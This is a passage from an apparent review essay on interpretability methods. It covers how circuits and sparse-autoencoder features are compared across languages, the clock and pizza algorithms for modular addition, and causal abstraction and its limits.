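In that analysis, the reported overlap between the language-specific features of different languages is also 77% to 89%. These figures don't fit the stated definition, because a feature can meet the 50% cutoff for two languages only if its active sequences are split exactly evenly between them. The layer pattern doesn't depend on this analysis.

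Their attribution graphs show how two languages can share features but use them to different degrees. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", the Arabic graph in the model with 90% English lacks a group of features for men and women that most other languages have. The group appears in Arabic from the 50% mixture onward. When the researchers added the missing group and suppressed features that copy "men", the model answered correctly.

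They tried strengths from 1 to 30 in each direction to find settings that worked, so the experiment is better evidence that the model can use these features in Arabic than that it normally uses them. Circuits for prepositions, unlike those for content words, remained largely language-specific in every mixture.

### Sharing a feature without sharing its value

Even if the same feature is active in two languages, the model may use different values of it. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether values from one language work in another. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters attempted school-level maths problems in six languages. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six, which left 60 to 202 per model.

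Bogdanov and Huang's sparse autoencoders allow at most 128 active features at each token. The shared fraction is the proportion of these 128 that are active in both languages. To test whether the shared features are interchangeable, they replaced the features' values in one language with their values in the other, at matching distances from the end of the reasoning. They then converted the features back into a residual-stream vector, added back the part of the original vector that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and checked whether the model's most likely next token changed.

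Two dictionaries were trained for each layer: one only to reconstruct activations, and a contrastive one also to produce similar features for the same problem in different languages. The table gives the range across layers for four of the models.

| Model | Shared fraction, ordinary dictionary | Predictions changed, ordinary dictionary | Shared fraction, contrastive dictionary | Predictions changed, contrastive dictionary |
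|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–97% | 18–63% | 85–94% | 28–77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12–62% | 17–36% | 16–67% | 7–30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–51% | 13–38% | 24–69% | 9–27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 1–17% | 5–27% |

Gemma shares nearly all its active features between languages, but swapping their values often changes its prediction. This is partly because each swap replaces more than 100 values, compared with fewer than ten in Llama. Bogdanov and Huang therefore divide the change in the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, by the number of shared features. With the ordinary dictionary, this gives 0.009 to 0.026 for Gemma and 0.004 to 0.018 for Llama, so Gemma's shared features are no more interchangeable than Llama's.

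The 90% overlap in Gemma is also weak evidence of how the model solves a particular problem, because Bogdanov and Huang report around 90% overlap even between different problems. Two random sets of 128 features from Gemma's dictionary would share only about 1%. The high overlap may be partly due to training the dictionaries on standardised activations but using raw activations in the main swapping experiment. Anything the model adds to every token would remain in the raw activations and could activate the same features each time.

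The experiment also lacks a realistic ceiling. Bogdanov and Huang sampled one solution per problem and language, so their same-language control apparently replaces a solution's values with identical ones, which should change almost nothing. Swapping values between two different English solutions to the same problem might also cause disruption, because the solutions may be at different steps or words at the same distance from the end. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the disruption is due to language.

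Many of the most consistently shared features activate at sentence endings or where the answer is introduced. They are strongest near the end of the reasoning, so they may reflect the solutions' common structure more than common mathematical steps.

### The dictionary is a choice of unit

Suppose the circuits for English and Spanish agreement contain the same five features, one of which is "plural subject". Their overlap is 5/5, or 1. A larger dictionary might replace that feature with "plural subject in English" and "plural subject in Spanish". The two circuits would then share four of six features, an overlap of 0.67, although the model has not changed.

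Researchers call this feature splitting. It can happen even when training succeeds, because the penalty on feature activations can favour it. Suppose the model's activation is $p+e$ on English plural subjects and $p+s$ on Spanish ones, where $p$, $e$ and $s$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for plurality, English and Spanish. A dictionary with separate directions for $p$, $e$ and $s$ needs two features per sentence, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with the combined directions $(p+e)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p+s)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one feature per sentence, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second dictionary, which splits plurality by language, has the lower penalty.

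Splitting requires more features. For 20 grammatical variables in five languages, a dictionary needs 25 features if each variable and each language has its own direction, but 100 if each pair has a combined feature. A larger dictionary has more room for these combined features. In a real model, the strength of a variable may vary independently of the language, which would limit splitting because one combined feature could not reproduce both.

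Ameisen and colleagues observed feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also seemed to be less general in larger transcoders. If prompts with the same answer share no feature for producing it, finding no shared features between English and French would be weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

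Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, which would have their own features. Similarly, a dictionary might have a general "plural subject" feature and a specific one for "llaves" that also represents its plurality. The general feature would then be active after "The keys" but not after "Las llaves", which would wrongly suggest that the model lacks the plural-subject variable in Spanish.

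Changing the training objective can change the verdict even when the dictionary size stays the same. In layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B, Bogdanov and Huang's ordinary dictionary gives a shared fraction of 14.8%, and their contrastive dictionary gives 36.5%. If each language has 128 active features, these correspond to overlaps of 0.08 and 0.22. The damage from swapping shared features fell from 0.046 to 0.029 per feature, which they count as an improvement. But the number of shared features more than doubled, so swapping all of them did more total damage (about 1.4, up from about 0.9) and changed more predictions (30.0%, up from 25.8%).

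The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting point of training. *SharedSAE* (2026) cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. A researcher with only one dictionary therefore can't tell how much an overlap score depends on the model and how much on that training run.

The kind of auxiliary network affects which interactions an analysis finds, as well as which variables. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in layer 1. This made the graph easier to read but hid a set of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. Two conditions could differ in this kind of mutual reinforcement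 and still have the same cross-layer graph.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns on each prompt as given, so they can show what a head moved from one position to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again. It doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt", which is the step that makes this induction.

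In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Two prompt formats could lead the model to find the answer in different ways and still produce the same graph. Such a graph would miss differences like those Franco and colleagues found in the signals they traced into one mover head under the ABBA and BABA templates. Features trained on the outputs of attention layers, like those of Kissane and colleagues, can describe what heads write, but explaining where heads attend also requires pairs of features, one from each position.

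The antonym circuits have this gap at a crucial step, the link between the antonym features and the features for largeness. Lindsey and colleagues say this link seems to run through attention, so their method doesn't capture it. The three graphs are therefore similar partly because each omits the same step. The interventions are evidence that the antonym features play the same role in each language, but not that they redirect attention through the same heads.

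Reconstruction error leaves a different gap, because an error node affects later features but the graph doesn't show where it came from or what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Comparing the scrambled request with a normally written one would cover only the part of the computation that the dictionary could describe. A comparison between languages could have a similar problem if the dictionary was trained on much more text in one than in the other.

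Swapping features has the same limitation. Bogdanov and Huang keep the original language's reconstruction error to avoid damaging the model in ways unrelated to the swap. But if that error contains information specific to the original language, keeping it may make the two languages seem more interchangeable than they are.

To measure how far the transcoder's interactions differ from the model's, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A difference between two graphs is therefore more credible when it concerns features a few layers apart than when it depends on a long chain of interactions.

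### Grouping features by hand

Since a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, researchers often combine related features into supernodes. On the acronym prompt, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial "D" mattered for the answer, and all three features affected the same later nodes, so the team treated them as one supernode.

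Grouping features into supernodes can correct for feature splitting. If the English and Spanish "plural subject" features go into one supernode, the overlap in the earlier example returns to 1. But supernodes are another form of coarse-graining, so they can hide real differences as well as remove artificial ones. Lindsey and colleagues compared supernodes, so they could describe the antonym circuits as very similar even though only ten of the 27 multilingual features appeared in all three graphs.

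Supernodes are also harder to compare than MLP blocks. Every neuron belongs to one block whatever the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues group features according to each feature's role on the prompt and the claim they want to examine. Some of the grouped features have several unrelated meanings, such as one that responds to "Michael Jordan" but more strongly to "synergy". If a researcher puts this feature in one group for the first condition and another group for the second, identical sets of features could produce different supernodes.

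The way a researcher groups features can determine the result of the comparison. A researcher who expects English and Spanish to share a mechanism may combine their plural features, while another may keep them separate. Harrasse and colleagues grouped features by hand, using automatic descriptions and examples of text that activated the features. They then intervened on the groups to check that the effects matched the descriptions. This supports the descriptions, but a different grouping might pass the same test. The comparison would be more convincing if researchers fixed the grouping rule before looking at the second language, or if someone grouped the features without knowing which language they came from.

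### Making the comparison less dependent on the dictionary

A comparison should at least use the same dictionary for both conditions, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 500 in another. The dictionary's training text should also cover the conditions equally, as Harrasse and colleagues arranged for their five languages. Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes and random seeds would show whether the verdict depends on either. Each dictionary needs its own ceiling, measured on paraphrases, and its own floor, measured on unrelated prompts.

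When two models are related, a researcher can use the first model's dictionary as the starting point for the second's. After giving a multilingual model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German, Harrasse and colleagues continued training the original transcoder on the new model's activations. They could then compare each feature with its earlier version by the angle between their directions. The largest changes were in late layers, where most language-specific features are. A single dictionary for several models, the approach named in the title of *SharedSAE*, would avoid the need to match features afterwards. But training a dictionary to find common features can increase the measured sharing, as Bogdanov and Huang's results for Qwen show.

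Researchers have also tried to make the level of detail explicit. Ameisen and colleagues point to "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which may allow general and specific features to coexist, and to meta-autoencoders, which researchers can use to look for common parts in features that another dictionary has split. With a hierarchy like this, a researcher could report that two languages share a general "plural subject" feature but differ in the more specific versions of it. The overlap at each level would still depend on how the hierarchy was trained.

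Comparing features by direction instead of index number reveals some of the similarity that splitting hides. In the example above, the split features $(p+e)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p+s)/\sqrt{2}$ count as completely different by index, but their cosine similarity is 0.5 because they share the component for plurality. General measures of geometric similarity are less informative about function. Bogdanov and Huang used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of two sets of activations. Their contrastive dictionaries raised CKA at nearly every layer of every model, but reduced the damage per shared feature at all 25 layers in Qwen, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi-3-mini, and none of the 16 in Gemma.

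A more direct option is to compare the features' effects. For subject-verb agreement, one could remove the plural features in each language and measure how much the preference for a plural verb over a singular one falls. Both languages need this shared metric because "are" and "están" are different outputs. If the dictionary has split the feature by language, the two versions should still have similar effects. Removing all the plural features together would be better than removing them one at a time, since their individual effects depend on how the dictionary splits plurality among them.

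Similar effects on simple prompts would not be enough to show that both languages represent the subject's number in the same way, however, because a feature for the number of the nearest noun could produce them too. The prompts should therefore include "The keys on the cabinet" and its Spanish translation, where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. The researcher could then take the number information from a singular Spanish subject and insert it while the model processes the English prompt. If the two languages share a representation of the subject's number, the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". The same swap between two English sentences would show how large an effect to expect.

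## Whether one level of description is the right one

A model can appear to use one mechanism in two conditions when researchers compare attention heads, but two mechanisms when they compare edges. One of these units may be the wrong one to compare, or "the same mechanism" may have no single meaning. The argument for the second view has three premises.

1. Two conditions can match at one grain and differ at another.
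2. Both descriptions can be accurate.
3. A single relation can't both hold and fail to hold between the same two things.

Two mechanisms can be the same in several ways, such as using the same heads or representing the same variables, so a claim that they are the same is incomplete until it specifies which.

The earlier example of four heads that swap connections is enough to establish the first premise. Experimental examples need more care, because a detail like Sheng and Fu's tie-breaking rule may produce an apparent difference between units. The third premise is a matter of logic. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute the second. The circuits in the four-head example plainly share every head but no edge, so a critic would have to argue that only one of these facts is about the mechanism.

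Once a researcher has chosen a level, the model determines whether two mechanisms are the same, so the verdict isn't arbitrary. Similarly, two copies of a novel can have the same text but different page numbers, and neither fact is a matter of opinion. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of similarity doesn't avoid the choice of level, because the degree also changes with the level, and averaging across levels would require choosing how much weight to give each.

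### Looking for a privileged level

Two prompts can share a mechanism only if some differences between their activations are ignored, and ignoring any of them means using a coarser description than the finest one. Even two English sentences about keys produce different activations in most neurons. This is a problem for the view that the finest description is the real one because the weights and the input fix everything else that happens in the model. On that view, two circuits that use different neurons are different mechanisms, whatever blocks they share.

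A list of a network's smallest parts can also miss a variable that the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers looked for sets of neurons that represented "the first pair matches" and found none. The network had spread this variable over many neurons, so they found it only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

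A more promising idea is that the model has its own units, which sparse autoencoders or other learned decompositions can recover. So far, the features these methods find depend too much on dictionary size, training objective and random seed to count as the model's own units. One could instead define the units by what the model's later computations use. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

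These conditions exclude information that a classifier can extract but the model ignores. More than one set of units can still meet them. Suppose one head depends on whether the subject is plural, and a later head depends on whether the subject is plural and the text is Spanish. Both variables would meet the conditions, but English and Spanish would share only the first.

A researcher could also choose the level to suit the purpose of the inquiry. Someone who wants to remove heads without damaging Spanish needs to know which heads Spanish uses. To monitor Spanish text with a detector trained on English, a researcher needs to know whether both languages encode a variable in the same way. Choosing by purpose is sensible, but it means accepting the argument's conclusion. The purpose determines which relation in the family matters, and whether that relation holds still depends on the model.

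### Coarse functions and fine mechanisms

Philosophers of mind have had a similar debate about multiple realization, the thesis that different physical mechanisms can produce the same psychological state. Pain is the standard example, since humans and octopuses may both feel it despite having very different nervous systems. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) objected that such examples describe the psychological state in less detail than the brain. When both are described at the same level of detail, they argued, much of the apparent evidence for multiple realization disappears.

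Some comparisons of circuits describe the function broadly but the mechanism in detail. For example, "copying a word from the prompt" covers both indirect object identification and Colored Objects, while a list of edges records every connection. It isn't surprising that such a broad function involves different edges in the two tasks. An equally detailed description of the tasks would separate them too, because one requires the model to avoid a repeated name and the other requires it to find the colour of a particular object.

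Matching the grain doesn't remove every case of multiple realization. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the copying rule fixed and still extracted circuits with different edges that were largely interchangeable. They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts can do the same job. Carrie Figdor's *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (2010) defends multiple realization on similar grounds, arguing that neuroscientists use a concept of this kind instead of assuming one structure for each function. But the circuits are a weaker example than they seem, because the intact model may have one redundant mechanism that pruning reduces to different subsets. Interchangeable neurons, such as those that help the model choose a word after "an", are a clearer example.

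Even when two mechanisms are described at the same level of detail, researchers have to decide which details count. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds*, Carl Craver (2009) examined the idea that scientists should lump phenomena together when the same kind of mechanism produces them and split them when different kinds do. He argued that decisions about whether two mechanisms are of the same kind depend partly on convention. A researcher could lump the ABBA and BABA templates together because the same mover head copies the name, or split them because that head receives different signals.

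### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition are a hard test of the relativity argument. Researchers have formulas for what these networks compute but still disagree about whether the computations are the same. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a modulus $p$, as hours do on a clock, so $10+3=1$ when $p=12$. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms found in transformers trained on this task with $p=59$. The main examples come from separately trained networks, so the comparison concerns variables and algorithms rather than shared heads or edges.

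Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. For some integer $k$ that the network settles on during training, let $w_k=2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ becomes the point

$$\mathbf{E}_a=(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a),$$

and $b$ becomes $\mathbf{E}_b$ in the same way.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, $u=w_k a$ and $v=w_k b$. It uses the identity

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$$

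and the matching one for the sine. Both require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention can do. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is then

$$Q_{abc}^{\text{clock}}=\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average is

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

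This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on the sum. Because the factor in front can be negative, pairs with the same sum can fall on either side of the centre, in two opposite "slices". The network removes the sign by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons (neurons that set negative inputs to zero) can compute easily. It can then use the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ to turn the half-angle into the full angle. The resulting logit is

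$$Q_{abc}^{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor shrinks the pizza network's logits for some sums. With $p=12$ and $k=1$, the correct answer gets a logit of 0.97 for $1+2$ but only 0.26 for $10+3$. For $1+7$, the points are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle, so every answer gets a logit of zero. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give small logits. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three.

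Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

- Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$. It was 99% in their example of a pizza network and 33% in their clock network.
- Distance irrelevance is the variation of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its variation across all pairs. A low value means that the logit depends strongly on the difference. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network.

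The pizza network had constant attention and the clock network had ordinary, trainable attention. Networks that mixed the two kinds of attention shifted fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the trainable share increased.

### One more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks may both follow a more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with one modulus into calculations with smaller ones. Suppose we want a sum modulo 91, which is $7\times13$. If the sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Sets like these, whose members differ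 by multiples of a divisor of the modulus, are called cosets.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful divisors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets. Consider a neuron whose input varies as $\cos(2\pi\cdot11x/n)$, where $n$ is the modulus. If $n=66$, the neuron gets exactly the same input for 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6, which form a coset. If $n=67$, it gets 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.98 for 12, but nearly −1 for 3. Numbers that give the neuron similar inputs form an approximate coset. In the abstract algorithm, the network learns several frequencies, uses each one to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the evidence.

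The algorithm needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues derive a bound on how many random frequencies are enough to separate the correct logit from the others. For $n=59$, the bound implies that five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit leads every other by more than a tenth of its own value. The number of frequencies needed for the bound grows with the logarithm of $n$. The derivation assumes logits of the clock's form, without the pizza's extra factor, but the number of frequencies in trained pizza networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

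McCracken and colleagues also found that most first-layer neurons in both kinds of network are close to a sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved the network's accuracy. Fitting neurons in later layers of transformers also required waves in $a+b$. When the modulus was 66, networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

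The abstract algorithm is broad, but it still excludes some networks, such as one that memorised every sum. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings typically uses about $n/2$ frequencies, so the logarithmic growth is a real finding about the other networks. A greater concern is how many networks the algorithm covers. Zhong and colleagues classified only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers as having circular embeddings and left the others for later work. A universal algorithm would have to account for those too.

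The two papers are compatible so far. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute their features very differently. The networks could therefore share an algorithm at one level and use different ones at another, as the relativity argument allows.

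Which level of description is useful depends on the purpose. To predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, one needs to know whether it uses the pizza algorithm, which is weak on pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of a circle. The abstract algorithm may be enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus.

### Whether the clock networks are really clocks

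A follow-up by several of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that networks with trainable attention don't learn the clock representation.

They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs before the ReLU. Suppose each neuron $i$ receives $\cos(w_k a+\phi_i)+\cos(w_k b+\psi_i)$, where the phases $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are fixed shifts. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs depend on only two quantities, $\cos w_k a+\cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k a+\sin w_k b$. These are the coordinates of the pizza's disc, up to a factor of two. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities, which describe a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Under these assumptions, the clock's circle can't occur in the first layer.

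Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the group they plotted from each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and both plots showed a disc. A network that received $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ side by side, without adding them, had a torus. The researchers also recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most in hundreds of trained networks, and compared the resulting distributions using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Networks with constant attention were 0.03 from those with trainable attention, and both were 0.17 to 0.20 from the networks with side-by-side inputs.

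We can't reconcile this claim with the original one by saying that each is right at its own level of description. If the clock algorithm places the sum on a circle before the first layer of neurons, and the neurons' inputs in the same network form a disc, at least one description of that stage is wrong or incomplete.

The evidence for a single algorithm is not conclusive either. Gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between networks with constant and trainable attention (a distance of 0.78 on the same kind of measure), although neither original measure separated every network. Some neurons in the networks with trainable attention also had an extra term that depends directly on $a+b$. A component that explains less than 1% of the variation could still have a large effect on the answer, and the plots can't rule this out. A better test would be to remove the extra term and check whether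 the logits become more like a pizza network's.

Later papers still distinguish the clock from the pizza. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites them as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also cites the proposed unification. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests both formulas on networks trained with several learning rules. Waves of the clock's form explained 81% of the variation in artificial pizza logits, so a good fit to the clock formula doesn't rule out a pizza. Adding waves of the pizza's form improved the fit by 0.19 for the artificial pizza but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. Those networks also had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976. Their logits therefore look like a clock's, but this doesn't establish what their first-layer neurons compute.

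### Causal abstraction as a way to fix a level

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm, and it requires a researcher to state the level of description at which they make a comparison. Geiger and colleagues treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, each with variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

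Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The algorithm describes the network correctly if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, one can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the outcome must be the same.

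In one task with four inputs, each 0 or 1, the algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. Both are zero if the first two inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. The map therefore translates this pair of neurons into the variable "the first two match".

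On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the answer is "different". If we replace the activations of the two neurons with those from an input that begins 1, 0, the algorithm predicts "same", because neither pair matches any more, and the network must give that answer too. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a proposed algorithm predicts the result.

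A level of description has three parts: the algorithm's variables, the map from the network's states to those variables, and the interventions that the map covers. Two conditions can match in a stronger sense, where one map works for both, or in a weaker sense, where they share only the algorithm. In the agreement example, English and Spanish match in the stronger sense if the same map gives the subject's number in both languages. If each language needs its own map, the match is weaker, because the network uses the same algorithm for both but encodes its variables differently.

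Under the same framework, whether the ideal clock and the ideal pizza can implement the same algorithm depends on what the algorithm outputs. If it outputs only the winning answer, both networks can implement "compute the sum and report it", provided they use enough circles to avoid ties. If it also outputs the height of the winning logit, the pizza, unlike the clock, needs another variable for the difference $a-b$.

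### When any algorithm fits

The definition depends on which maps are admissible. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the four-input task that computes the answer directly from all four inputs. It also checks whether the first two inputs match but never uses the result. But we can define a new variable that is true when this unused result equals the final answer. This variable is true exactly when the last two inputs match, so the circuit now appears to make both comparisons and combine them.

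The translation works only with unusual interventions. Holding "the first two match" at true requires setting the unused result to true and rewriting the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task if there are no limits on the map between them.

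- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable and store it in a separate coordinate. After an intervention on that coordinate, the map's inverse can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

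Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They measured fit as the share of interchange interventions on new examples for which the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction. For indirect object identification, the algorithm first determines whether the repeated name is the one mentioned first or second. With powerful nonlinear maps, this algorithm fit randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly, even though such models can't do the task. In Pythia-410M, the fit was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With linear maps, the fit came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

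This is the same kind of variable that Kissane and colleagues found evidence for in GPT-2 Small. Their experiment doesn't have this problem, because they patched the outputs of attention layers directly and didn't train a map.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies the first input before computing the answer. Even their nonlinear maps were right only about half the time, which they attribute to the maps having too little capacity. Both good and poor fits can therefore result from the map rather than the model.

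### When several algorithms fit

Even with a reasonable map, more than one algorithm may fit the same network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this in toy models in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, an exhaustive search found several different circuits, interpretations and causal alignments that met current standards for an explanation. Chen and colleagues note that the models and tasks were simple, and that the paper uses a different notion of a circuit from theirs. Chen and colleagues' own circuits for indirect object identification suggest a similar problem in GPT-2 small, at least for subgraphs.

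Sometimes this is harmless, because one algorithm is a coarser version of another. An algorithm that checks the first pair and then does the rest in one step is compatible with one that checks both pairs separately. The abstract algorithm for modular addition would relate to the clock and pizza algorithms in the same way.

Other alternatives conflict, but only on some inputs. If the four inputs are all 0 or 1, pairing the first with the second and the third with the fourth always gives the same answer as pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth. With three or more possible values, the answers can differ. For the inputs A, B, A, C, neither pair matches under the original grouping, so the answer is "same". Under the other grouping, only one pair matches, so the answer is "different". A wider range of inputs can therefore rule out an algorithm that fitted a narrow test.

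Different algorithms can fit a model's behaviour in two conditions even if the model processes both the same way. For example, one algorithm might be found to fit its behaviour in English and another its behaviour in Spanish, when each would fit both. Researchers should test every candidate algorithm in both languages before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

### Restricting the maps

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop the map from doing the network's work.

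- They can limit the kind of map. The strictest option assigns each variable its own set of neurons. A looser one allows a rotation of each layer's activations before assigning variables to coordinates.
- They can limit the interventions. One common rule uses only activations that the network produces on real inputs. Geiger and colleagues also require that interventions on different variables don't interfere, so that applying them in either order gives the same result.
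- They can measure the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues point to methods from earlier work on classifiers trained on a network's activations, which include testing how much the classifier can memorise, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and preferring maps with a short description.

Many studies restrict the map to linear functions, of which rotations are one kind. This blocks the trivial result but assumes that networks encode information linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues are less willing to assume linearity and cite evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. A linear map could miss such a variable,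 making two conditions that share it look different.

A randomly initialised copy of the model is a useful control under any of these restrictions. If the algorithm fits the random copy as well as the trained model, the fit is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Testing on new examples is also necessary, although Sutter and colleagues' maps succeeded on new examples even in random models.

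Researchers comparing two conditions, such as English and Spanish, can run a stricter test by training a flexible map on English alone, freezing it, and using it to predict the effects of interventions in Spanish. A map trained on both languages together could detect the language and decode each one differently, which would make separate encodings look like a shared one. Accurate predictions from the frozen map would be good evidence that the model encodes the variable the same way in both languages. If the frozen map failed but a new map of the same kind worked in Spanish, the model might still use the same algorithm in both languages but encode its variables differently.
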